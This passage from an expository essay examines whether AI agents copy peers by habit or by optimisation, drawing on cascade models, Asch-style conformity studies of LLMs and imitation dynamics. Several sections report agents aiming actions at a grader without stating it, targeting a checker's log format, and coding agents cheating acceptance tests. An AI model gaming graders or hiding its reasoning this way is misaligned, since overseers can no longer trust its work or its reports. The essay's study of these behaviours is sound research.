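in favour of the habit. It would be a mistake to report that the agent has a habit with near certainty. The ratio compares only two hypotheses, and neither fits well. A copying rate of 0.7 fits the same data about 22 times better than the pure habit does:

(0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁶) / (0.9¹⁴ × 0.1⁶) ≈ 22

Some of that advantage comes from choosing 0.7 after seeing the data. If every rate between 0 and 1 had seemed equally likely beforehand, the advantage would be about 5 to 1. Still, an agent that copies 90% of the time would copy 14 or fewer times in only about 1% of such experiments.

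The agent may be a mixture that follows the habit in three quarters of its runs and optimises in the rest, or it may use a single process that responds weakly to payoffs. Suppose it copies in 90% of runs when the two methods have equal payoffs. The swap then lowered its log-odds of copying by 1.35, to a rate of 70%. By the formula at the start of this section, doubling the payoff gap should lower the log-odds by another 1.35, reducing copying to 38%. The mixture predicts hardly any change, because the habitual runs would keep the rate at 67.5% even if the optimising runs never copied. A second condition with larger payoffs would therefore be more useful than repeating the first.

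### The identification problem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what one could infer about an agent's goals from a complete record of its behaviour. They split a policy π into a reward function R, which ranks what the agent might do, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

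For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. One example is the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. An agent that copies the majority may therefore want the records to arrive intact and plan sensibly, want nothing and copy regardless, or want the records destroyed and plan so badly that it always picks the worst action for that goal. More data on its behaviour will not distinguish these cases, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

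Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the trivial utility function of ones and zeros, because that function can have a short description. One can write the shortest program that generates the agent's choices and add a line that awards 1 to whatever the program returns. No planner and reward function that fit the choices can be much shorter than this, because applying the planner to the reward function also generates the choices. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot separate an agent whose reward function favours intact records from one whose reward function favours destroying them.

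This also applies to the table of predictions. Even if an agent answers like an optimiser in all five rows, the planner that ignores rewards fits its policy too. The experiments can still eliminate rules stated in advance, such as "choose what most of them chose". To go further, an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be derived from behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's motives.

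How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, but their argument is qualitative and relies on people having many biases. It may not hold for a small network with one task. Developers of such a network can also inspect its weights and training history.

### Scoring the two readings

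One response is to state the assumptions openly and compute which reading they favour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system as a device if they specify its responses directly, and as an agent if they specify a goal that it pursues with occasional errors. They give each description a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

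P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, while an agent could have any of the four balloons as its goal. The method classified running in circles and following walls as device behaviour. A direct path to the magenta balloon was over 900 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. The method classified the triangle as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

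The classification depended on whether the observer allowed agents to change goals. For a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent description scored much higher if goal changes were allowed, but the device description scored higher if agents had to keep one goal. The score also has no category for "neither". It gave a random walk of 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device, although both descriptions predicted the walk slightly worse than assigning each move a probability of one quarter.

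Scores of this kind measure as-if optimisation. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network plays well without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights, even if its play is reactive. They also discuss a thermostat, which is about equally simple to describe as a reaction to temperature or as an agent with a preferred temperature. Similarly, both descriptions of majority copying on ordinary files predict the same choices, so the probability stays at one half however many files the agent sees.

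MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a utility function predicts behaviour than chance does. Let π_β be a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. For a single decision among n actions, the score of a policy π is

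max over β of E[log π_β(action | situation)] − log(1/n)

where the average is over what π actually does. In their example, a mouse heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β gives its actions an average log-probability of −0.50, and a coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69.

The same calculation works for the copying agent. Suppose it copies in 90% of runs when copying pays and in 70% when the payoffs are swapped, with equal numbers of runs and equal gaps in payoff. Overall it picks the better-paying method 60% of the time, which gives a score of 0.02 towards payoff. It agrees with the majority 80% of the time, which gives a score of 0.19 towards agreement. Pursuit of payoff therefore explains this agent's behaviour poorly, but we can't tell from the higher score whether the agent values agreement or merely has a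 habit that produces it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the outcome being scored is the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They also found that scores for optimal policies fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success then gives less evidence of trying.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective. A mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger, and an observer has to choose the level of detail. They also imagine two mice that watch each other. To interpret the second mouse's move, the first must know how the second decides, which depends on how the second interprets the first, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. This is a serious obstacle for agents that react to one another as they work, but it matters less for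 the shared file, which lists choices teammates have already made. An observer of the file would still have to choose the level of detail, since acceptance, acceptance within an hour and intact records are all candidate goals.

A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by first measuring what a model can do and then comparing its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. An experimenter could ask the copying agent, in a separate run, to estimate the success rates of X and Y from the file. If its estimates favour Y but it still uses X, it isn't acting on its own estimates. If its estimates are wrong, it may be an optimiser that reasons badly.

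### Evidence from inside the network

Internal evidence can help when two theories predict the same behaviour, as a case from animal research shows. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. On another theory, passivity is the default under prolonged shock, and animals that can end the shocks learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment, as Schulz and Scheuber recount. Amat and colleagues distinguished between the theories by silencing a region of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but a day later they were as passive in a new task as rats that had never had control, which favoured the theory that passivity is the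 default.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the behaviour and internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with published weights. The model moved one step at a time through a grid shown as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was tracking the goal. But when the grid contained a key and no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress because they usually have that role in the games in its training data. A model that looks goal-directed in one test can therefore still respond to irrelevant cues in another.

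A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity, could identify what occupied each cell with about 70% accuracy and placed the agent and the goal roughly where they were. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the probe decoded, so some apparent mistakes may be sensible moves based on an inaccurate internal map. The 58% figure needs caution because several directions are often equally good and some matches would arise by chance.

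A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing activity in one layer had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced it in every layer at once, at certain positions in the text. They leave open whether the information causes the model's choices.

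For the copying agent, the corresponding experiment would be to find where the network represents the success rate of X, lower that value without changing the file, and see whether the agent switches to Y. Because the file stays the same, a switch could not be a response to a familiar story about failing methods. If the agent stays with X even though the probe reads the rate correctly, the rate is probably not driving the choice.

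An agent's stated reasoning is weak evidence for or against optimisation, though it is easier to collect than experimental results. A model may settle on X first and then write out probabilities and utilities in the form of a textbook answer, or it may use outcomes without mentioning them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses training to change what models believe about their graders, and also reports figures for two versions of OpenAI's o3 line of models. They wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any stated reasoning about the grader. A stronger test of a written calculation is to edit it, for instance by swapping the success rates of X and Y, and see whether the choice changes to match.

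### Crossing behaviour, results and beliefs about the grader

Most of these tests set one rule against one optimiser. A crossed design can separate several candidates at once by varying what most peers did, which method the checking program accepted, and what the agent believes about that program, each independently of the others. The most informative files are those in which the majority and the results conflict. Suppose the program rejected all four jobs done with X and accepted the one done with Y, and the teammates had chosen their methods to keep the records intact. The candidates then choose as follows:

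| What the agent believes about the checking program | Majority habit | Success habit | Optimiser that values intact records | Optimiser that values acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts a job if the records arrived intact | X | Y | Y | Y |
| It looks only at the log format, and only Y writes the right one | X | Y | X | Y |
| It looked only at the log format, and its replacement accepts only the format that X writes | X | Y | X | X |

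Each column has a different pattern. When the verdicts carry no information about the records, the optimiser that values intact records relies on its teammates' judgement and uses X. The optimiser that values acceptance follows the old verdicts until it learns that the new program will reverse them. An agent that avoids observed failures would match the success habit here, so separating those two requires more methods.

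The full design has twelve conditions, which combine two majorities, two sets of results and three beliefs. It also needs the files without a conflict, because the optimisers differ from the habits in how one factor changes the effect of another. Verdicts should influence an optimiser only to the extent that it believes they bear on what it values. A study that varied only the verdicts would find the same effect in the success habit and in both optimisers.

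Published experiments have varied some of the factors in this design. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested combinations of what happened to a peer and the size of the fine. In Vaid's experiments with coding teams, telling agents how acceptance worked was enough to produce the first cheat, and showing them a working cheat had no more effect when it was attributed to an accepted teammate than when no source was given. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) randomly assigned agents a silent, honest or deviant peer.

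The last of these also shows that a sound design can miss an effect. The peer posted its message only after every agent had run its tests once. In an exploratory analysis of the logs, the peer changed behaviour only in models that were still deciding at that point. The GPT agents never read the message, because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed. An experimenter who saw only their final choices might have wrongly concluded that they ignore their peers.

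## Copying the majority

An agent that aims only for the right answer will often do what most of its peers do, because several independent judgements are usually more reliable than one. It should stop following the majority when wrongly choosing their option would do enough harm, or when its peers' judgements are less independent than they look.

### When the majority is worth following

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, initially equally likely to be right. Five peers look into it independently, each with a 70% chance of getting it right. Four say A and one says B. The agent has looked into it too, with the same reliability, and its own evidence (its private signal) points to B.

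As in the shared-file example, each judgement multiplies or divides the odds by 0.7/0.3. There are four for A and, counting the agent's own, two for B:

odds of A = (0.7/0.3)⁴ × (0.3/0.7)² ≈ 5.44, so P(A) = 5.44/6.44 ≈ 0.845

If both possible mistakes are equally bad, a maximiser gives up its own answer and chooses A.

Now let wrongly choosing A cost k times as much as wrongly choosing B. The expected loss is k × (1 − P(A)) from choosing A and P(A) from choosing B, so A is the better choice only if

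P(A) > k/(k + 1)

When k is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909. The maximiser then stays with B, even though it calculates that A is probably right. If all five peers had said A, the probability of A being right would have been 0.967, and the maximiser would have followed them at these stakes.

Suppose instead that only one of the four peers that chose A looked into the question and the other three copied the answer. That leaves one independent judgement for A and two for B, so the odds of A are 0.3/0.7 and its probability is 0.30.

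| Case | Probability that A is right | Probability needed to choose A | Maximiser | Majority copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent peers, equal stakes | 0.845 | 0.5 | A | A |
| Wrongly choosing A costs ten times as much | 0.845 | 0.909 | B | A |
| The four A-peers share one judgement | 0.30 | 0.5 | B | A |

The maximiser doesn't have to be sure that its peers copied to choose B. With equal stakes, it should choose B if, before seeing any votes, it gave a probability of more than about 17% to these four peers sharing a single judgement. Four matching votes are much more likely if the peers copied than if they worked separately, so the agreement makes copying more plausible. This matters for teams of software agents because several copies of one network may well make the same mistake without reading each other's work.

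### Information cascades

Rational agents can also follow a crowd that has very little evidence behind it. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, both published in 1992, model this. In both models, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the private signals behind them.

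With signals that are right 70% of the time, a cascade can start as follows:

1. The first person has only their own signal and follows it. Suppose they choose A.
2. If the second person's signal also says A, they choose A. If it says B, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume that they go with their own signal.
3. If the first two people chose A, the third infers two signals for A. Even if their own signal says B, the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of A, so they choose A.
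4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A whatever their signal was, and learns nothing from that choice. They are in the same position as the third person, and so is everyone after them.

Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel out and the third person starts afresh, so a cascade begins once one answer is two ahead. It settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 0.155, however long the queue is. A hundred people who pooled their signals would almost never be wrong. Even so, it is reasonable for each person in a cascade to copy, since relying on their own signal alone would make them wrong 30% of the time.

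In a more extreme example from Banerjee's introduction, people initially have slightly more reason to expect restaurant A to be better than restaurant B. Of a hundred customers, 99 have a signal in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second customer's signal cancels out the first's, so the second customer follows the slight initial preference for A, and everybody else ends up there too.

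A herd on a wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that its members copy out of habit. But a rational herd breaks up easily. The fiftieth person in the queue, with a signal for B, gives A a probability of only 0.7, because the 49 earlier choices provide only as much evidence as two signals. That person should choose B if wrongly choosing A would be more than 2.3 times as bad as wrongly choosing B. A newcomer whose signal for B is right 90% of the time should also choose B, since that signal favours B by 9 to 1 and the crowd favours A by only 5.4 to 1. An agent that simply copies the majority would choose A in both cases.

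### People in cascade experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned this model into a laboratory game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The experimenters picked one of two urns at random. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn, heard the earlier guesses, and then publicly guessed which urn it came from. The experimenters paid for correct guesses. Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

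That result fits rational inference, but all the signals in this game are equally strong, so counting them gives the same answer as working out the probabilities. Anderson and Holt therefore added four light balls to each urn. A light ball then favoured the first urn by only 6 to 5, while a dark ball favoured the second by 2 to 1. After two light balls and one dark, counting favours the first urn, but the second is more likely by about 1.4 to 1. When the two methods disagreed, some participants chose the urn favoured by the count.

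Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 experiments based on the same model, which gave enough data to estimate which choice paid best in each situation, given how people actually played. When it would have paid to follow others against their own signal, most players failed to do so. In those situations they earned 53% of the possible payoff, which Weizsäcker describes as only slightly better than choosing at random. The average player gave up their own signal only when the odds against it were above 2 to 1, whereas a player maximising their payoff would do so at any odds above 1 to 1. In Anderson and Holt's original game, someone who sees two matching guesses that contradict their own ball faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so the average player would be indifferent between following the guesses and following their own ball.

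These players followed the majority too little, which is evidence against a plain habit of copying it. They may have had a different habit, such as trusting their own signal unless the others agreed overwhelmingly. Or they may have been comparing outcomes but overestimating how often other people make mistakes. In a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue that Weizsäcker's measurement could make rational players look irrational, because his payoffs depend on estimates of the prior and the signal quality, although both were publicly known.

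### Conforming to be right and conforming to fit in

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. On some trials, seven to nine actors had already agreed on an obviously wrong line. Participants gave the same wrong answer on about 32% of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

The number of votes doesn't easily explain such a large drop. If each actor had a 70% chance of being right, seven votes to none would favour the wrong line by about 376 to 1, and six to one would still favour it by 69 to 1. Only people whose confidence in their own eyes fell between those odds should have changed their answer. A more natural explanation is that people found it easier to disagree once somebody else had.

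Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational from normative conformity in 1955. Informational conformity means treating other people's answers as evidence about what is true. Normative conformity means going along with others to gain approval or avoid rejection. Either can be a habit or the result of weighing outcomes. For instance, an employee who agrees with the boss after considering the consequences of a bad review is conforming normatively and maximising expected utility. Evidence of normative conformity therefore shows what an agent responds to, but not whether it acts from habit or weighs outcomes.

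Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested the two influences separately in six models. Each model played one of twenty people at a meeting, voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. In the prompt, the model privately preferred one fruit, and the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. The ballot was secret in one version and public in another. With four colleagues against them, four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was public.

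GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Five of the six models conformed more under that condition. Five also conformed more when the prompt said the colleagues had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting, which gave the models an informational reason to agree.

The reaction to the review looks like optimisation, since only a consequence of the vote changed. But a model trained on many stories about offices might also associate reviews with conforming. One could test this by telling the model that the reviewers reward independent judgement. A model that maximises its chance of a good review should then conform less, whereas one that reacts to the word "review" should keep conforming.

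Another result favours habit. The prompt described past meetings in which colleagues had repeatedly supported one speaker, who wore a green shirt. Three models conformed more to a different speaker in a green shirt than to one in a yellow shirt. One model showed the opposite, and two conformed to neither. Shirt colour has no bearing on which fruit would look better. A maximiser could treat it as the sign of an influential faction, but nothing in the prompt suggested that there was one. Bito and colleagues repeated each prompt 120 times, but for most of the models the repeats add little evidence, because they were run at or near temperature zero, where the same prompt nearly always produces the same vote.

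They also examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 70B. The sentence about public ballots and the sentence about better-informed colleagues changed this activity in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers. Bito and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the two kinds of conformity differently. However, two sentences with different meanings should produce different activity whether or not the model then conforms in two different ways.

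### Language models against a wrong majority

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Asch's design for twelve models with published weights and 3 to 72 billion parameters. They first asked each model a question alone. If it answered correctly, they asked again in a fresh prompt that showed seven peers all giving the same wrong answer. On average, models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. Among the six models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone, the rate was 10.4%, compared with 32% for Asch's participants. The comparison is rough because Asch's participants judged lines they could plainly see, while the models mostly answered science questions and logic puzzles. On a text version of the line task, which was hard for small models, five of the twelve models conformed more than Asch's participants did.

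Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. A maximiser would do the same, because its peers' votes matter more when its own evidence is weaker. But a habit can produce the same pattern if seeing a majority always shifts the model towards the majority's answer by a fixed amount. That shift changes the model's answer on hard questions but not on easy ones, where the model favours its own answer by a wider margin.

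The two explanations make different predictions when the question is hard for the peers. If seven peers agree on one of two possible answers, their agreement favours that answer by 376 to 1 when each is right 70% of the time, but by only about 4 to 1 when each is right 55% of the time. A maximiser that learns its peers are struggling too should therefore give their votes much less weight, while a fixed push towards the majority would stay the same.

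Soffer and colleagues also replaced some of the wrong peers with allies who gave the right answer. One ally made no difference on average. The four largest models conformed slightly less with one ally and less still with each additional one. Without writing out any reasoning, the two smallest models conformed in 27.8% of trials with no allies, 29.2% with one, 25.2% with two, 15.2% with three and 3.5% with four. Four allies out of seven are a majority, and Soffer and colleagues describe this pattern as a majority-count rule. When the models reasoned before answering, the two smallest models' rate fell more gradually, from 14.3% with no allies to 5.5% with five, which looks more like weighing evidence.

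A sudden drop doesn't prove that a model is counting, though. Suppose a model is certain of some of its correct answers and guessed the others. A maximiser would never change the answers it was certain of. It would change a guess whenever the majority disagreed, even by four to three, and keep it when the majority agreed. Its average rate of switching would then drop just as suddenly. Ruling this out would require measuring the model's confidence in each answer before it saw the votes.

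The clearest sign of habit in this experiment is the effect of group labels. Soffer and colleagues told the models that they belonged to Group Blue and that every participant belonged to Group Blue or Group Green, with no further explanation. Conformity was 16.4% when the wrong majority was blue and 4.2% when it was green, compared with 13.3% without labels. The labels are no guide to who is likely to be right, so a maximiser of accuracy alone should ignore them. Soffer and colleagues think that the models probably picked up the pattern from text in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders. A maximiser whose objective included loyalty to its group would behave similarly, but nothing in the prompt rewarded loyalty. When the models reasoned before answering, the gap was smaller, with conformity at 8.0% for a blue majority and 4.8% for a green one, compared with 6.7% without labels.

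Newer and more capable models also conform, but only within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill the blank in a sentence a hundred times to find its preferred words. They then offered it four words and said that other participants had all chosen one it preferred less. With ten participants, the models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if they had regularly written it themselves, 30 points more often if it was a close synonym they had never written, and no more often if it had a very different meaning.

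An agent that simply adopted the majority's answer would have done so in all three cases, so these models' answers evidently also depended on what they would have chosen without the majority. The majority could still have had the same effect on the odds each time, such as multiplying the odds of choosing its word by ten. A word that the model would have chosen 30% of the time would then rise to 81%, while one that it would have chosen once in a thousand trials would rise only to about 1%, which is barely noticeable in a hundred trials.

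Conformity also rose as the number of participants went from one to five, but it hardly changed between five and ten. Ten independent votes are much stronger evidence than five, so a maximiser's conformity should level off like this only if the maximiser allows for the possibility that the participants' answers have a common source. A habit of conforming when everyone seems to agree would produce the same pattern without that assumption.

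### Instructions to stand firm

Developers who worry about conformity can tell a model to trust its own judgement. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the drawbacks of such instructions. They tested 23 models with published weights on a broad set of exam questions (MMLU), hard science questions (GPQA) and short factual questions without answer options (SimpleQA). When four peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA. The researchers also tested cases where the model had been wrong and the peers were right.

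Every instruction that significantly reduced yielding to wrong peers also reduced yielding to right ones. Reflection, the strongest published method, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct exam answers but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, Reflection is worth using only where an agent is right among wrong peers about twice as often as it is wrong among right ones. Hussain and Nielbo's own instruction, which told the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name, had a similar effect, with a gain of 4.9 points and a loss of 10.7.

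If peers give only their answers, even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell the right majorities from the wrong ones. It could only decide how much weight to give the votes. The trade-off is therefore not evidence for either habit or optimisation.

Hussain and Nielbo asked the models to reason step by step before answering, with the peers' answers still in view. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where the models could work out the answer for themselves, this made them 7.2 points better at resisting wrong peers and 9.6 points better at accepting right ones. In subjects that mostly require recall, it changed neither figure significantly. This favours optimisation, because the models relied less on their peers when they had good evidence of their own and still accepted correct answers. But a model that has written out a derivation may simply report the result without weighing it against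 the votes. Giving it a derivation that it has reason to doubt would show whether the votes still affect its answer.

### Herding in populations of models

Copying has different effects when each agent's answer becomes evidence for the next. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), seven agents repeatedly judged whether news claims were true, and a formula combined each agent's judgement with those of its neighbours. When every GPT-4o agent could see all the others, the group was right 74% of the time if agents gave their own judgement no weight, 80% if they gave their neighbours' judgements none, and 85% at the best setting in between. Denser networks agreed sooner but were more likely to agree confidently on a wrong answer. Because the formula set the weights, the experiment measured only the effects of copying, not why a model would copy when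 nobody has fixed the weights for it.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lets language models make their own choices in a design based on Music Lab, a study in which people in separate online markets chose from the same 48 unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, agents in 16 separate populations of 720 could also see how many recommendations each song had already received, while agents in one population of 1,440 could not. In half of the populations with counts, the list also put the most popular songs first.

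The counts made recommendations drift away from what agents chose on their own. On the researchers' measure, the models drifted about nine times as far as people had when the songs were in random order, and about four times as far when the most popular came first. More capable models drifted less. Early choices had a lasting influence. For all 13 models, when the most popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal among agents who saw no counts.

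In 15 of the 16 human markets that displayed download counts, choices in the second half were closer to the songs' independent appeal than choices in the first half. The models showed no consistent correction, and their average change was close to zero when the most popular songs appeared first. Some of the difference may come from the task, since people listened to the songs and chose how many to try, while the models read lyrics and always chose four. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark.

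The lack of correction suggests that the models gave the counts too much weight relative to their own reading of the lyrics. But a maximiser could produce some of the same herding. An agent that has seen only titles has good reason to pick the songs that earlier readers recommended. If everyone does this, few agents read the less popular songs, and a good song can stay near the bottom even if every recommendation is honest.

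A song can have many recommendations simply because many agents have read it. A maximiser would use the share of readers who recommended each song, but the agents never saw that figure. If an experimenter displayed the number of readers next to the number of recommendations, a maximiser should switch to songs that few agents had read but most of those readers had recommended, while an agent that follows the recommendation count would keep choosing the songs with the most recommendations.

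## Copying the successful

An agent can learn things from its peers' results that it can't learn from counting their choices, but each result depends partly on luck. Several rules qualify as copying the successful, and they handle luck differently. One never lowers expected payoff under conditions that can be stated exactly. Others can lead a whole population to the worse option.

### The best result is often the luckiest

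Suppose a safe option always pays 4, while a risky option pays 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The risky option pays 3 on average, so an agent that knows the odds and maximises expected payoff chooses the safe one. A second agent doesn't know the odds but sees the latest results of ten peers, five on each option. It follows a rule economists call imitate-the-best, which means choosing the option that produced the highest single result. It chooses the safe option only if all five peers who took the risky one got nothing, which happens with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. It therefore chooses the option with the lower average payoff about 83% of the time.

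*Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) distinguishes this version of the rule from one that compares the average result of each option. A maximiser that doesn't know the odds would also use all the results. Suppose it knows that the risky option pays either 10 or nothing, and estimates the winning rate as (wins + 1) / (results + 2), as in the shared-file example. It chooses the risky option if ten times this estimate is more than 4. The table shows how often each agent ends up with the risky option. A coin toss settles ties between averages.

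| Results seen for each option | Copies the best single result | Copies the best average | Maximises expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 32% | 47% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 17% | 23% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2% | 2% |

With few results, the maximiser does worse here than the agent that compares averages, because it initially expects the risky option to pay 5 on average. That expectation would be reasonable across many risky options but is too optimistic about this one. With more results, both agents improve, while the one that copies the best single result becomes almost certain to choose wrongly. An experimenter could therefore distinguish that agent from the other two by showing an agent more results with the same winning rate.

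A cleaner test would be to tell the agent the true odds. Peers' results would then add no information, so a maximiser should make the same choice whatever its peers earned. It might choose the risky option because it likes risk, but that preference wouldn't depend on whether a peer had just won. An agent that still copies the most successful peer is using that peer's result as a cue.

### Proportional imitation

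Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, looked for a copying rule that does not make people worse off on average when results depend partly on luck. In his model, people repeatedly choose among the same options. Each person remembers only their own last choice and result, and sees the last choice and result of one other person. Schlag called a rule "improving" if someone who replaces a random member of the population and follows the rule can never expect to do worse in the next round than in the last. This must hold whatever results the options give, within a fixed range, and however many people use each option.

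Some rules pass trivially, such as never switching. Among the improving rules, Schlag selected one as the best, and economists call it proportional imitation. A person who uses it changes options only by copying, never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the gap:

probability of copying = (peer's result − own result)/(highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

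In the example, payoffs range from 0 to 10. When a user of the risky option observes a user of the safe one, there is a 0.7 probability that the observer has just earned nothing. If so, the observer copies with probability 4/10, so the chance of switching to the safe option is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. When a user of the safe option observes a user of the risky one, there is a 0.3 probability that the observer sees a win. If so, the observer copies with probability 6/10, so the chance of switching to the risky option is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The difference of 0.10 equals the difference in average payoffs, 4 − 3, divided by 10.

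This is no coincidence. If S and R are the results of the two options, the net movement towards S is

(E[max(S − R, 0)] − E[max(R − S, 0)])/10 = E[S − R]/10

because the positive part of any number minus the positive part of its negative is the number itself. A lucky win attracts copiers in proportion to its size, and losses drive users away in the same proportion, so only the difference in means is left. The rule needs a limit on payoffs, because otherwise a large enough gap would push the probability of copying above 1.

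Other rules produce the same net movement. *Social learning under heterogeneous preferences* (Ertner, 2022) describes one in which a person ignores their own result and copies a peer with a probability equal to the peer's result as a share of the maximum. In the example, the chances of switching are 0.4 towards the safe option and 0.3 towards the risky one. In another rule, a person ignores the peer's result and is more likely to copy the peer's choice the worse their own result was. The chances are 0.7 and 0.6, so the difference is again 0.10. A population can therefore move towards the better option just as fast when nobody looks at anybody else's results. An observer who sees only this movement can't conclude that people are copying successful peers.

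All these rules assume that everyone wants the same thing. Ertner proves that if a population contains two types of people with different preferences, and nobody knows which type they are observing, no such rule can guarantee that both types end up with their preferred option.

### How a population can climb without anyone calculating

Let p be the share of a large population that uses the safe option. If people observe each other at random, a user of the risky option observes a user of the safe one in p(1 − p) of all cases, and the reverse happens equally often. In each round p therefore changes by

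p(1 − p)(0.28 − 0.18) = p(1 − p)(4 − 3)/10

Write u for the average payoff of the safe option and m for the average payoff of the whole population. Since m = 4p + 3(1 − p), the difference u − m equals (1 − p)(4 − 3), and the change in p becomes

p(u − m)/10

Apart from the factor of 10, which only sets the speed, this is the replicator equation. An option's share grows when it does better than the population average and shrinks when it does worse. Biologists use the equation to model types of animal that reproduce at different rates. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, derive it from proportional imitation for any number of options. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof for people who compare single results, lucky or unlucky, instead of long-run averages.

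If half the population starts with the safe option, 52.5% use it after one round and about 90% after 22 rounds. The population's average payoff rises each round by p(1 − p)(4 − 3)²/10. Because the difference in payoffs is squared, this change can't be negative, whichever option is better.

So a population can move towards the highest expected payoff even though none of its members calculates expected payoffs. Each member needs only a subtraction and a random draw. If a team of software agents gradually settles on the best method, that is no evidence that any of them optimises internally. Similarly, a model trained to imitate its own successes may improve without containing an optimiser.

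Copying the successful has limits that a maximiser doesn't share. Szabó and Fáth call imitation "non-innovative" because it cannot introduce an option that nobody in the population uses. They also point out that in a finite population of pure imitators, everyone eventually makes the same choice and never changes it. That choice may, by chance, be the worse one.

### Using only the order of results

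Under a simpler rule, imitate-if-better, a person copies the observed peer whenever the peer did better, however small the gap. This works well in the example, where the chance of switching is 0.7 towards the safe option and 0.3 towards the risky one.

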